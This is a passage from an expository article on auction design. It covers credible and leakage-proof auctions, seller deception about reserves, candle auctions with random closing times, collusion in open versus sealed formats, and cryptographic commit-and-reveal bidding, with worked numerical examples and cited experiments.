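| **First-price, restricted bids and a secret reserve** | Exactly 0.5, or 0.625 and above | 0.263 |
| **Optimal auction** | Reserve of 0.5 or 0.75, depending on cost | 0.266 |

In the second auction, bidders with values between 0.5 and about 0.72 all bid 0.5, and those with higher values bid at least 0.625. A seller with a cost of 0 accepts any bid, while one with a cost of 0.5 refuses bids of 0.5. Because the auction permits no bids between 0.5 and 0.625, the high-cost seller can turn away weak bidders without refusing a profitable offer. The seller comes within about 1% of the optimum, so the seller loses very little from the impossibility result in this case.

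A seller who wants to call each bidder only once can also use what Banchio and colleagues call a price waterfall. The seller offers each bidder a price in turn and must sell to the first who accepts. This is credible if the seller has chosen the most profitable prices, because any change would produce a less profitable list. With two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, and a seller whose cost is 0, the best prices are 0.625 for the first bidder and 0.5 for the second. The seller then earns 0.391 on average, 6% less than in the optimal auction.

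### A lower reserve for the last bidder in a Dutch auction

In a Dutch auction, the seller can't use one bidder's offer to demand more from another, because the first acceptance ends the sale, but the seller can gain from the opposite lie.

Suppose three bidders each have a value of 1 or 2, and the seller's cost is 0.7, so the correct reserve is 2. The seller phones the bidders in turn, and the first two decline to pay 2. An honest seller would offer the last bidder the same price. The bidder accepts half the time, for an expected profit of 1/2 × (2 − 0.7) = 0.65.

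Instead, the seller pretends to have a cost of 0 and says that the price may fall to 1. The last bidder thinks that two rivals might still stop the clock. A bidder who values the item at 2 therefore accepts at 1.86 to avoid losing it, while one who values it at 1 accepts at 1. The seller's expected profit is (1.86 + 1)/2 − 0.7 = 0.73.

This works only because the last bidder doesn't know that the others have dropped out. A bidder who knew this would wait for the price to reach 1, and the seller would do better to insist on 2. With two bidders instead of three, each worries less about losing to a rival, so a bidder with a value of 2 would accept at 1.67, and the lie would earn the seller only 0.63.

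The seller also needs to communicate with each bidder privately. At a flower auction where all the buyers watch the same clock, the seller can't let the price fall for only one of them. A seller could do this in a descending-price sale held by phone, or on a website that shows each user their own screen.

### Why the ascending auction survives

An ascending auction can be both optimal and credible even if the seller's cost is private and the seller and bidders communicate only in separate calls. The difference is that the seller can go back to an earlier bidder and ask for more.

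Suppose two bidders have uniform values, the seller's cost is 0, and the first bidder has agreed to 0.6 before the seller calls the second. The seller could treat 0.6 as a new cost and ask the second bidder for 0.8, selling to the first at 0.6 if the second refuses. This brings in

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.640

on average. But the seller can instead ask the second bidder to beat 0.6, and then raise the price until one of the two quits. Sixty percent of the time the second bidder's value is below 0.6, and the item sells for 0.6. Otherwise both values are between 0.6 and 1, and the price averages 0.733. The overall average is 0.653, so continuing the ascending auction is better than inventing a high reserve.

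Banchio and colleagues show that Akbarpour and Li's proof extends to the general case, because each bidder still does best to stay in the auction until the price reaches their own value, whatever they believe about the seller's cost.

Vartiainen, in *Auction Design Without Commitment*, also singles out the ascending auction. He finds that versions of it are the only auctions a seller can stick to when they can reject the result and auction the item again as often as they like. In his model, an intermediary such as an auction site collects the bids and publishes a result. If the result includes the winner's highest bid, the seller can reopen the sale and demand that amount. An ascending auction, or one with proxy bidding, reveals only that the winner is willing to pay at least as much as the runner-up. The winner knows that the seller can't commit to holding out for more, so the seller has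 to settle for the runner-up's value.

His model assumes that bidders know the seller's value for the item and that all signals are public, so it doesn't cover the phone calls above. It also needs an intermediary that won't tell the seller the winner's limit. A site with many customers and a small commission is easier to trust with that limit than an agent working closely with one seller.

### Announcing the reserve

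A seller who prefers a sealed first-price auction can make it credible by announcing the reserve to all bidders before contacting any of them. In the first example, a seller who had publicly set a reserve of 1 couldn't tell the second bidder that it was 2. The reserve can still depend on the seller's cost, so the auction can be optimal.

Banchio and colleagues point out that a public deadline works too. If the seller announces that they will accept bids only at noon on Sunday, as in some house sales, they can tell each bidder the reserve privately beforehand. The seller sees no bids until it is too late to change the reserve they told each bidder.

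Some sellers can't or won't make such announcements. They may want to keep the sale secret, or they may not know in advance when the item will become available. Bidders may not want others to know that they took part.

An announcement also doesn't stop the seller from making a deal with one bidder beforehand. In the example with values of 1 or 2, a seller with a cost of 0 could approach the first bidder with this offer:

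- If you bid 1, I will announce a reserve of 1 and run the auction as usual.
- If you bid 1.48, I will announce a reserve of 2. If nobody meets it, I will quietly sell to you at 1.48.

A bidder with a value of 2 would earn at most 0.25 in the honest auction. Under the deal, they win when the other bidder's value is 1, and earn an average of 0.52 × 1/2 = 0.26. The seller's expected revenue rises from 1.67 to (1.48 + 2)/2 = 1.74. Most of this gain comes from the other bidder, whose average profit falls from 0.083 to zero.

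The deal has to stay secret. If the other bidder knew about it, they would infer from an announced reserve of 1 that the first bidder's value was only 1, and would bid 1 instead of 5/3. A bidder who sees a high public reserve might also notice later that the item sold for less. But house prices often become public only after the sale closes, and prices for other goods may never become public.

The optimal ascending auction resists deals of this kind. The other bidders stay in until the price reaches their values, whatever the seller announces, so the seller and the favored bidder can't gain by misleading them. Banchio and colleagues prove this for a seller who approaches only one bidder, before hearing from anyone else. They don't consider a group of colluding bidders, or an agent who makes the deal for a bribe.

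### Showing one bidder's offer to the others

So far the seller has used an early bid to set a false reserve. The seller could also show the bid to later bidders, which involves no lie. House sellers in Ontario can do this legally. According to *Number and content of competing offers*, guidance from the province's real estate regulator, RECO, the seller's agent must tell everyone who makes an offer how many competing offers there are, but may share all or part of what is in them only if the seller directs it in writing. RECO warns sellers in *Dealing with competing offers* that buyers may pull out if their offers won't be confidential, or take steps to protect the contents.

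*Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets* models a seller who decides whether to share bids after receiving them. Its main application is Ethereum, a blockchain where specialist firms bid for the right to decide what goes into the next block of transactions. Some firms have faster connections and can still respond when it is too late for the others. The model has three stages:

1. The slow bidders submit their bids.
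2. The seller sees these bids and chooses which of them to show to each fast bidder. The seller can hide bids but can't invent them.
3. The fast bidders bid simultaneously. The highest bid wins, the winner pays it, and ties go to the fast bidders.

With only one fast bidder, the seller keeps the early bid secret, because that bidder would match a leaked bid but may bid more than necessary against a hidden one. With two or more, a disclosed bid acts as a reserve price for the competition between them. Suppose there are one slow and two fast bidders with uniform values, and each bids two-thirds of their value because nobody expects a leak. If the slow bidder bids 0.60, the seller earns 0.606 on average by keeping the bid secret and 0.621 by showing it to both fast bidders. If the slow bid is only 0.40, the seller earns more by keeping it secret, 0.492 instead of 0.472. A fast bidder with a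 value of 0.8 would bid 0.53 without seeing the slow bid, 0.63 after seeing a bid of 0.60, and 0.50 after seeing one of 0.40.

The seller would therefore like to reveal bids above about 0.48 and hide lower ones. But fast bidders who understand this will treat silence as a sign that the slow bid is low, and will bid less. The seller then gains by revealing the highest of the bids they had been hiding. This lowers the cutoff, so silence suggests an even lower bid, and the same reasoning applies again. The paper proves that with at least two fast bidders and one slow one, the seller shares some information with probability 1 in every equilibrium.

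The next table compares sealed bidding with an auction in which both fast bidders always see the slow bid, again with uniform values.

| | All bids sealed | Both fast bidders see the slow bid |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's revenue** | 0.500 | 0.457 |
| **Slow bidder's expected gain** | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| **Each fast bidder's expected gain** | 0.083 | 0.117 |

The seller loses about 9% of revenue, even though sharing a high bid is profitable once that bid has arrived. The slow bidder still bids two-thirds of their value, but now wins only if both fast bidders' values are below that bid. In other settings, slow bidders may also change how they bid, delay their bids or look for a channel the seller can't leak from. The paper finds that if the seller can promise to keep one channel sealed, slow bidders will use it and the fast bidders will lose their advantage.

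The paper also proves that, under its assumptions, a seller who commits to sharing bids with a fixed group of fast bidders never earns more than one who runs a sealed first-price auction. This is because, as with a corruptly favored bidder, the item sometimes goes to someone without the highest virtual value.

This comparison assumes that all bidders draw private values independently from the same regular distribution and that there is no reserve price. Even with the optimal reserve, disclosure couldn't beat a sealed first-price auction, which would then be optimal among all auctions. The model also leaves out collusion and covers a single sale, so sellers can't build a reputation for discretion.

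The private-values assumption matters most for house sales. Buyers who are unsure of a house's resale value can learn about it from a rival's offer. The paper cites Milgrom and Weber's result that a seller in such a setting can gain by committing to reveal information. So a homeowner can't assume that the 9% loss applies to them, or even that sharing offers will lower the price.

Experimental evidence on sharing offers comes from procurement, where the buyer runs the sale and wants a low price. In *The Effect of Offer Verifiability on the Relationship Between Auctions and Multilateral Negotiations*, Thomas and Wilson (2001) had 16 students act as buyers and 48 as suppliers. Each buyer negotiated by text message with two or four suppliers, who could all see the best offer so far. The same groups also took part in second-price auctions.

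Thomas and Wilson compared the prices with those from an earlier experiment, in which buyers could describe rival offers but not prove them. Prices were highest in second-price auctions, followed by negotiations with verifiable offers, negotiations with unverifiable offers, and sealed first-price auctions. Being able to prove a rival's offer therefore didn't get buyers a better price, even though a supplier who can't check the buyer's claims has good reason to doubt them, since the supplier might otherwise cut their price to beat an offer that doesn't exist.

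The ranking supports keeping bids sealed, but it isn't a direct test of the Ethereum model. The suppliers were all equally fast, and the comparison between verifiable and unverifiable offers uses different groups of participants. The aggressive bidding seen in other first-price experiments may also explain part of the ranking.

A seller who wants to keep bids sealed has to convince bidders that it won't leak them, because bidders know it will be tempted to once the bids are in. For Ethereum, *Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets* suggests that large sellers could rely on their reputations, and that others could use secure hardware or an intermediary that commits to keeping bids secret.

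## Designing an auction that still works when bids leak

A seller who can't keep bids secret can choose an auction in which seeing a rival's bid early doesn't help. Häfner and colleagues work out which auctions have this property. In their theory, the designer writes the rules but can't control who sees whose moves. The rules also can't depend on who saw what, because nobody can prove it.

### What leakage-proof means

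The theory divides a sale into stages. Everyone knows what happened in earlier stages, but within a stage several bidders may have to move at the same time. A sealed-bid auction has a single stage, while an ascending auction has one for each price. A leak lets a bidder see another bidder's move in the current stage before choosing their own.

A leakage order describes which bidders can see which others' current moves. If B sees A's move, then A can't see B's, and anyone who sees B's move also sees A's. Bidders know whose moves they can see but may not know who can see theirs. They have a common prior, meaning that they all start with the same beliefs about how likely each leakage order is.

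Take an equilibrium s of the auction without leaks, in which bidder i with value vᵢ does sᵢ(vᵢ, h) after the public history h. When bids can leak, a bidder's strategy may also depend on what they know about the leakage order, λᵢ, and on the moves they have seen early, aᵢ. The equilibrium s is leakage-proof if, for every common prior and every way of informing bidders about the leakage order, the auction has an equilibrium ŝ in which

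ŝᵢ(vᵢ, λᵢ, h, aᵢ) = sᵢ(vᵢ, h)

at every point that bidder i can reach by following s. Bidders may see each other's moves, but they do best to ignore them.

Häfner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium is leakage-proof exactly when no bidder who sees all the other bidders' current moves at every stage would want to depart from their plan. Partial leaks don't need a separate check, because a bidder who sees only some of the moves has to average over what the others might be, and if keeping to the plan is best in every case, it is also best on average.

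The definition requires one equilibrium of this kind but allows others. Truthful bidding is a leakage-proof equilibrium in a second-price auction, but the spiteful and cooperative bidding that Fischer and colleagues observed can still occur.

### Why a robust auction has to be leakage-proof

Suppose the designer wants each bidder to expect a certain profit, Uᵢ(vᵢ), which depends on the bidder's value but not on who sees whose bid. By the main theorem, an auction can achieve this under every pattern of leaks if and only if it has a leakage-proof equilibrium with the same profits, once the designer removes any moves that nobody makes in that equilibrium. The designer can also require a certain kind of result, such as the item always going to the bidder who values it most.

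If bidders ignore leaks, their profits can't depend on them. For the converse, Häfner and colleagues consider leaks that are rare but complete. Suppose there are two bidders. There is a 98% chance that neither sees the other's moves, and each bidder has a 1% chance of being the only one who sees every move the other makes. A bidder who sees nothing can't tell whether the other is watching, but the chance of that is only 1/99, so they have little reason to worry.

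As the chance of a leak shrinks towards zero, the strategies of the bidders who see nothing approach a limit, which must give each bidder the profit Uᵢ(vᵢ). A bidder who sees everything could ignore the leak and earn about the same. If they could earn more by using it, they would, and their profit would exceed Uᵢ(vᵢ). But the designer's auction is supposed to give them exactly Uᵢ(vᵢ) whatever they see. So using the leak can't raise their profit, which makes the limiting strategies leakage-proof.

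The leaks must be rare so that the other bidders keep bidding as if there were none. They must also be complete so that the argument covers every possible use of leaked information, since someone who sees everything can also act on only part of it.

The theorem doesn't apply if everybody always knows who sees whose bids, because bidders can then use a different equilibrium for each leakage order. Häfner and colleagues construct a two-player game that produces the intended outcome whether neither player sees the other's moves, only the first does, or only the second does. However, no single equilibrium of the game holds in all three cases.

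### How the four formats do

Second-price and ascending auctions are both leakage-proof. They are strategy-proof, so a bidder should do the same thing even after seeing a rival's bid or learning who is about to quit.

The first-price auction generally isn't robust to leaks. With two bidders and uniform values, seeing the other bid first raises the expected profit of a bidder with a value of 0.8 from 0.32 to 0.55. Because the leak changes the bidder's profit, the theorem implies that no relabeling of the rules or the strategies can make this result robust. A few special cases are robust. For instance, if the seller allows only one bid amount, the auction is a posted price, and knowing who else has accepted it doesn't help a bidder.

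A Dutch auction is strategically equivalent to a first-price auction if bids don't leak, but the details of the clock matter if they do. On an ordinary clock, every bidder can accept at every price. Suppose one bidder has a connection fast enough to see another's acceptance on its way and get theirs in first. They then have the same last look that spoils the first-price auction, because they can let the price fall past the point where they would have stopped it and accept only when somebody else tries to.

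Häfner and colleagues avoid the problem by letting only one bidder act at a time. The seller makes offers to the bidders in a fixed order, everyone hears the answers, and the first acceptance ends the sale. A bidder who sees a rival's acceptance early can't act on it because it isn't their turn. This makes the auction leakage-proof, but it needs more steps. With ten bidders and a hundred prices, the seller may have to make a thousand offers.

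### Revenue from a single item

Häfner and colleagues prove that when one item is for sale, no pattern of leaks changes the highest expected revenue the seller can get, and that a leakage-proof auction can earn it.

Leaks can't raise the seller's maximum revenue because a bidder can always copy what someone with a lower value would do after seeing the same information. A bidder who values the item at 0.8 can act as if the value were 0.7, pay what a 0.7 bidder would pay, and gain 0.1 more than that bidder would from winning. In the standard model, this option forces the seller to leave bidders a profit, and every bidder has it, however much or little they see.

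If values come from one regular distribution, a second-price auction with the optimal reserve earns the maximum. With irregular distributions it may not. Suppose two bidders each value the item at 2, 3 or 4, with probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%. When values rise in steps, the virtual value is

v − (next value − v) × (1 − F(v)) / f(v),

which gives 1, −1 and 4. The seller would rather sell to someone with a value of 2 than to someone with a value of 3, but can't favor the lower value, since bidders with the higher one would pretend to have it. The best the seller can do is to treat the two values alike, which economists call ironing. A second-price auction separates them and earns at most 2.70.

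The one-at-a-time Dutch auction can treat them alike with just three offers:

1. Offer the item to the first bidder for 2.80.
2. If they decline, offer it to the second bidder for 4.
3. If they decline too, offer it to the first bidder for 2.

A first bidder with a value of 4 earns 1.20 by accepting at once. If they wait, they get the item for 2 only if the second bidder declines, so they earn 0.6 × 2 = 1.20 on average and have no reason to wait. With a value of 3, waiting is better, because it earns 0.60 instead of 0.20. Average revenue is

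0.4 × 2.80 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 2 = 2.80,

which is the most that any auction can earn here. The offers go down in order of virtual value, but the prices don't, since the bidder whom the tie-breaking rule favors pays less. A strategy-proof auction could earn as much by treating bids of 2 and 3 as equal, so for a single item the seller never has to give up strategy-proofness to get the maximum.

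A seller who cares only about revenue might also be content with an auction that isn't leakage-proof. In another of the paper's examples, two bidders each value the item at 1 (with probability 4/5) or 5 (with probability 1/5). They first play rock-paper-scissors, and the winner gets priority if they later report the same value. Average revenue is 1.80, the maximum, under every leakage order, and the item always goes to a bidder with the highest value. But a bidder who sees the other's hand wins the game every time. Bidders therefore have a strong reason to spy on each other, since a bidder with a value of 5 expects to earn 3.20 by seeing the other's hand, compared with 1.60 in a fair game and nothing if the other bidder is the one who sees.

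### Two units and four questions

When a seller has several identical units and bidders may want more than one, strategy-proofness can reduce revenue even without leaks. Häfner and colleagues show that leakage-proofness can reduce it by less. They use an example from Gershkov and colleagues with two bidders and two units, both of which the seller must sell. Each bidder values the first and second unit at (1, 1), (2, 1) or (5, 3), with equal probability. The best strategy-proof auction earns 38/9, or about 4.222, on average. The best auction of any kind, assuming no leaks, earns 191/45, or about 4.244.

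Four public questions are enough to earn the higher amount when moves do leak:

1. The seller asks the first bidder whether they have the highest values, (5, 3).
2. The seller asks the second bidder the same thing.
3. If the first bidder said no, the seller asks whether they have the middle values, (2, 1).
4. If the second bidder said no, the seller asks them the same thing.

The bidders' answers determine who gets what and what each pays. The next table assumes the second bidder answers truthfully. It shows how much a first bidder with the highest values gains by saying so, and how much by claiming to have the middle values.

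| Second bidder's values | First bidder claims (5, 3) | First bidder claims (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **(1, 1)** | Both units for 2: gains 6 | 40% chance of both units, average payment 0.20: gains 3 |
| **(2, 1)** | Both units for 8: gains 0 | One unit for 2: gains 3 |
| **(5, 3)** | One unit for 5: gains 0 | Nothing: gains 0 |
| **Average** | 2 | 2 |

The first bidder doesn't know which row applies, so they are willing to tell the truth. If they knew that the second bidder had the middle values, they would lie and gain 3. The auction is therefore not strategy-proof, and it would fail if the bidders submitted sealed reports and the first bidder saw the second's. Asking the bidders in turn prevents this, because the second bidder hasn't yet said anything that could leak when the first bidder answers. The second bidder answers after hearing the first, and the payments take this into account.

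The gain is only about 0.5%, so the example matters mainly as proof that leakage-proof auctions can earn more than strategy-proof ones. The result is also fragile. A sequence of public questions can always earn the maximum when there are two bidders, two units and three possible sets of values, ordered as they are here, and the second unit is worth no more than the first. With a fourth set of values, a third bidder or a third unit, it sometimes can't. If both the values and the virtual values of every unit rise together from one type of bidder to the next, a strategy-proof auction already earns the maximum.

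### Seeing a move and knowing a value

The main theorem covers any mechanism (any set of rules that turns people's choices into a decision), not just auctions, and it allows one person's information to matter to another. The idea behind it goes back to *Posterior Implementability in a Two-Person Decision Problem* (Green and Laffont, 1987), which considers two people who talk informally before they sign a contract. Each can still change their mind after hearing the other, so an agreement holds only if both are satisfied when they finish talking.

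Their main example is a joint venture. Each partner has private information, θ₁ or θ₂, about how good the project is, and sends a message, m₁ or m₂. The project then goes ahead with probability g(m₁, m₂). In an ordinary equilibrium, the first partner's message has to be best on average over the messages the second might send. In a posterior equilibrium, it has to be best after they have seen the one the second did send. It must maximize

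g(m₁, m₂) × E[u₁ | θ₁, m₂],

where the second factor is what the first partner expects the project to be worth to them, given both their own information and the other's message. The same must hold for the second partner.

For example, suppose each partner's information is a number spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the project is worth to each partner their own number plus half the other's. Each says yes or no, and the project goes ahead only if both say yes. In equilibrium, each says yes if their number is above −0.2. A partner who hears a yes infers that the other's number averages 0.4, which adds 0.2 to the project's value, so −0.2 is the break-even point. A partner who hears a no can't change the outcome. Neither wants to change their answer after learning the other's, so this is a posterior equilibrium.

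This equilibrium would no longer hold if the partners learned each other's numbers. If both numbers are −0.1, both partners say yes to a project that is worth −0.15 to each of them. In an ex-post equilibrium, each person's strategy is still best after they learn everybody's private information. Green and Laffont point out that truthful, detailed messages usually reveal too much for a posterior equilibrium. They prove that in their setting, the probability that the project goes ahead can take essentially only two values, and that the boundary between them is shaped like a staircase.

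The check for leakage-proofness given earlier extends posterior equilibrium to games with several stages. Häfner and colleagues use two examples to show that it differs from ex-post equilibrium.

The first is matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. In equilibrium, both choose at random. Neither player has any private information, so the equilibrium is ex-post. But a first player who sees the other's choice can match it every time and earn 1 instead of 0 on average, so the equilibrium isn't leakage-proof. This can happen only because the players randomize, since an ex-post equilibrium without randomizing is always leakage-proof.

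The Dutch auction is the opposite case. Suppose two bidders have uniform values, and one with a value of 0.8 plans to accept at 0.40. If that bidder learned that the rival's value was 0.2, they would know that the rival won't accept until the price falls to 0.10. They could wait until 0.11 and earn 0.69 instead of 0.40, so the equilibrium is not ex-post. It is still leakage-proof, because nothing the rival does during the sale reveals the rival's value in time for the bidder to use it.

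| Format | Still best after seeing rivals' moves? | Still best after learning rivals' values? |
|---|---|---|
| **Second-price** | Yes | Yes |
| **Ascending** | Yes | Yes |
| **Dutch, one bidder at a time** | Yes | No |
| **First-price** | No | No |

A Dutch auction therefore protects bidders against someone who watches the sale but not against someone who has read their plans. If a board approves a maximum price on Monday for a sale on Friday, a rival who gets hold of the minutes can accept a price just above that maximum. The same problem affects bidders that are smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. Their code is public, so anyone can work out in advance how they will bid (Häfner, 2021, *Research Update*).

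### Bidders who wrongly think they are being watched

The revenue limit depends on the common prior. If bidders' beliefs about leaks contradict each other, a first-price auction can earn more than the supposed maximum. Häfner and colleagues show this with two bidders whose values are at least 1/2 and follow

F(v) = 1 − (v + 1/2)⁻².

The optimal reserve is 1/2, and the highest possible revenue under a common prior is 5/6 (about 0.83), which an ordinary first-price auction earns. Suppose instead that nobody can see any bids, but each bidder is convinced that the other can see theirs. They can't both be right, since a leak runs in only one direction.

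A bidder who believes this expects to win only if their bid b is above the rival's full value, so they maximize (v − b) × F(b). The best bid is b = t − 1/2, where t solves

t³ + t = 2v + 1.

For a value of 4.5, t is 2 and the bid is 1.50, compared with 1.17 in an ordinary first-price auction. For a value of 2, the bid rises from 0.93 to 1.02. Every bidder with a value above 1/2 bids more than usual, and average revenue is about 0.94, 13% above the maximum.

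This is of little use to a seller. The result depends on the distribution of values, and Porter and Shoham's analysis implies that with uniform values, a bidder who expects to be watched bids the same as before. The effect also lasts only while bidders wrongly believe they are being watched. Encouraging that fear by actually letting one bidder see the others' bids doesn't help, because Häfner and colleagues' limit implies that under a common prior, the seller's gain from suspicious bidders can never make up for the loss to informed ones.

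### Closing the auction at a random moment

Leakage-proof auctions make leaked bids useless. In a candle auction, bidders call out rising bids until the auction ends at a random moment, and the highest bidder at that point wins. Bidders can still react to leaked bids, but waiting to do so is risky because the auction could end first.

Häfner traces candle auctions back to at least 1368 in France, where people used them to settle inheritance disputes. The auctioneer lit a candle, and the last bid before it went out won. This didn't work very well because a candle rarely goes out early, so people waited until the flame began to flicker. Some tried to cough it out. Samuel Pepys saw such a sale in England and wrote in his diary that the bidders shouted and then argued over who had been first. A computer can instead choose the closing moment at random, with every moment in the period equally likely,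 and cryptography lets bidders verify that nobody tampered with the draw.

The problem of waiting also affects modern auctions with a fixed end. eBay's auctions end at a set time, whereas Amazon's used to continue if somebody bid near the end. *Last Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, by Roth and Ockenfels, explains why bidders with private values may wait until the last moment when the end is fixed. Because very late bids may fail to arrive, bidders who wait can avoid a bidding war without agreeing to do so. Suppose two people both value an item at 100. If they bid early, they push the price up to 100 and gain nothing. If both bid in the last second and each bid has a 10% chance of getting lost, each person has a 9% chance of being the only bidder. A sole bidder gets the item for almost nothing, so each person gains about 9 on average, at the seller's expense.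 In simulations by Duffy and Ünver (2007), artificial bidders learned to bid late when the end was fixed, and the seller earned less than when the end could be extended.

Leaks make a fixed end time worse, because a bidder with a faster connection can respond even to a last-second bid. Häfner and Stewart (2021), in *Theoretical Analysis of Parachain Auctions*, study two bidders who take turns in a fixed order. In every round, the second bidder sees the first's bid before it counts, and the winner pays their own bid. With a fixed end time, both wait for the final round, which becomes a first-price auction where the first bid always leaks. With uniform values, revenue is 1/4 and the first bidder's expected gain is 1/12, as before.

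When the auction may end in any round, waiting is too risky for the first bidder. They raise their bid step by step, and the second bidder matches each bid that is below their own value for the item. The first bidder can then adjust as they learn about the second's value. If every round is equally likely to be the last, the result approaches that of a second-price auction as the number of rounds grows. Revenue approaches 1/3, the first bidder's expected gain approaches 1/6, and the item goes to whoever values it most. If the bidding settles within the first ten of a hundred rounds, for example, there is a 90% chance that the auction ends after that, so the early, low bids rarely determine the outcome.

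Ending the auction at a random time also makes shill bidding risky. A seller pushing up the price has to take the lead at least briefly, and if the auction ends then, they have bought their own item. This protection matters most for bidders whose limit is public, such as smart contracts.

These results come from a model with only two bidders, one of whom is always faster. Häfner and colleagues cite later work by Gehrlein, Häfner and Oechssler, who find that quickly rising bids are approximately an ex-post equilibrium. The field evidence comes from Polkadot and Kusama, two related blockchains that used candle auctions from 2021 to 2024 to lease slots to other projects. In 70 auctions with at least two competing bidders, the winner's highest bid averaged 97% of the highest final bid on Polkadot and 90% on Kusama, so the slots mostly went to the bidders willing to pay the most. The price at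 the random closing moment averaged 84% of what it would have been at the very end on Polkadot and 78% on Kusama.

The 16% and 22% figures don't measure what the random end cost the sellers, because with a fixed end people would have bid differently, and probably later. To compare the rules directly, the same researchers had 162 students in Heidelberg bid in groups of three, with a random end, a fixed end or an end that each new bid postponed. Revenue and efficiency did not differ significantly. Neither study isolates the effect of leaks, because all the students saw the bids at the same time.

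An earlier experiment in Magdeburg shows more clearly how the closing rule affects the timing of bids. In *Sudden Termination Auctions* (Füllbrunn and Sadrieh, 2006), 216 students bid in second-price auctions with several rounds. In one version, the auction always ended after the sixth round. In another, it could end after any round, with a chance of 5% after the first, 10% after the second and so on, and lasted 5.3 rounds on average. With the fixed end, experienced bidders offered less than 40% of their value until the last round. With the random end, the median bid was 100% of value in the first round. A third version could end after either the fifth or the sixth round, and serious bidding began in the fifth. Revenue and efficiency were again about the same in all three.

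The experiments confirm that a random end makes people bid early, but they do not show that it earns the seller more than a fixed end when nobody has an information advantage. It may earn more when bidders are unsure of the item's quality, since *A comparison of Candle Auctions and Hard Close Auctions with Common Values* reports a better outcome for the seller, both in theory and in the laboratory. The case for using a random end against leaks still rests mostly on theory. Blockchain designers treat it as a remedy, and *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (2026) mentions random and extended closing times as responses to last-second bidding and to bidders who see pending bids early and exploit them.

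### Do open auctions help bidders collude?

A seller who switches to an open auction because of leaks may help a cartel. Suppose two bidders with values of 0.8 and 0.6 agree that the first will win and the second will stay out. In a sealed first-price auction, the first then bids 0.01. The second is tempted to bid 0.02 and earn 0.58, because the first won't find out until the auction is over. In an ascending auction, the first would notice immediately and keep bidding. The second can't win at a profit, so they have no reason to break the agreement. A sealed second-price auction has the same weakness, because the first can bid 0.80 and still pay almost nothing if the second stays out.

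When several items are for sale, bidders may be able to collude without talking. Klemperer (2002) describes how they can use the early rounds of an ascending auction to signal who should win what, and then stop raising the prices. He cites Germany's 1999 sale of ten blocks of radio spectrum, in which each new bid had to be at least 10% above the last. Under such a rule, a bidder who opens with 100 on each of five blocks and 110 on each of the others is in effect proposing that a rival take the first five for 110 each and leave the rest alone.

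Experiments give this worry some support. *Bidding behavior in multi unit auctions* (2016) found that sealed auctions of several units earned more than open ones, because some bidders in the open auctions coordinated on very low prices. Whether the auction was open mattered much more than the pricing rule. Sherstyuk, in *Collusion in private value ascending price auctions*, found that bidders could collude in ascending auctions without communicating, as long as they had enough to gain.

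However, sealing the bids doesn't prevent collusion when bidders can pay each other. Agranov and Yariv (2017), in *Collusion through Communication in Auctions*, let participants talk before sealed first-price and second-price auctions. Talk alone lowered prices only a little. When participants could also transfer money, more than 70% of the auctions ended at approximately the minimum price, and the two formats did about equally badly. A leak can also remove sealed bids' protection against collusion. If the cartel's chosen winner sees the other bids before submitting their own, they can outbid anyone who breaks the agreement, just as in an ascending auction.

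The objection also doesn't apply to every open format. In a Dutch auction, a cartel member who breaks the agreement does so by accepting the current price, which ends the sale before anyone can respond. The Dutch auction therefore resists both leaks and this way of enforcing an agreement, although a seller whose cost is private may still have reason to cheat.

The closing rule also affects collusion. Füllbrunn (2011) notes that with a fixed end, a bidder can appear to go along with a cartel and then defect at the last moment, but cannot do so if every late bid extends the auction. In the Heidelberg experiment, where participants could chat before each auction, they made significantly fewer collusive agreements when the auction ended at a random time.

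Another possibility is an ascending auction that tells bidders only whether their own bid is currently the highest. They can't see each other's bids or identities, or how many others there are. *Explaining Early Bidding in Informationally-Restricted, Ascending-Bid Auctions* (Cho, Paarsch and Rust, 2024) studies this format, which an executive of a Korean rental-car company invented in 2002 because of suspected collusion. Hiding this information makes it harder for a cartel to check on its members, but the format depends on secrecy that a leak would break.

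The choice depends on whether leaks or collusion would cost more. The table compares the two losses when bidders' values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The first column repeats the loss from a single favored bidder in a first-price auction without a reserve. The second shows the loss when all bidders collude in an auction with a reserve of 1/2 and the bidder with the highest value buys at the reserve.

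| Bidders | Loss from a leak | Loss from collusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 4% | 28% |
| 10 | 1% | 39% |

With two bidders and a reserve price, a leak is a bigger problem than collusion. Without a reserve, a cartel of all the bidders would pay nothing. With more bidders, a leak costs the seller very little and collusion costs a lot, although ten bidders would find it harder to agree than two. A seller who expects all ten to collude can raise the reserve to 0.79, which reduces the loss from 39% to 13%. If the bidders compete after all, the higher reserve costs the seller about 5%.

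## Sealing bids with cryptography

A seller can also use cryptography to keep bids unreadable, even to the seller, until it is too late for anyone to respond to them.

### Commitments

A cryptographic commitment is a sealed value that its author can open later but can't change. To commit to a bid b, a bidder picks a long random number r, computes c = Commit(b, r) and sends out c. To open the commitment, they publish b and r, and anyone can check that Commit(b, r) equals c. A good scheme is hiding (nobody can learn anything about b from c) and binding (nobody can find a different bid that gives the same c). If the calculation didn't include r, a rival could compute the commitment for every plausible bid and look for a match.

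An auction also needs a commitment scheme that stops rivals from altering a sealed bid and submitting it as their own. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) describes the Pedersen scheme, in which a bidder commits to a bid b by sending c = gᵇ × hʳ, where g and h are public numbers and r is a secret random number. A rival who multiplies c by g² gets a commitment to b + 2 without learning b. The rival can submit this commitment and, after the first bidder reveals b and r, open it as a bid exactly 2 higher. Digital signatures can prevent this.

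### A commit-and-reveal auction

Suppose two bidders with values of 0.8 and 0.6 take part in a second-price auction with a reserve of 0.5. With commitments, it runs as follows:

1. Each bidder sends the seller a commitment to their bid.
2. The seller forwards all the commitments to both bidders.
3. Each bidder opens their commitment.
4. The seller forwards the openings. The bidders check them, and the 0.8 bidder wins and pays 0.60.

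Neither bidder can respond to the other's bid, because both have committed before either opens. The seller can't invent a bid of 0.79 after seeing the bid of 0.80, because the winner already has the full list of commitments.

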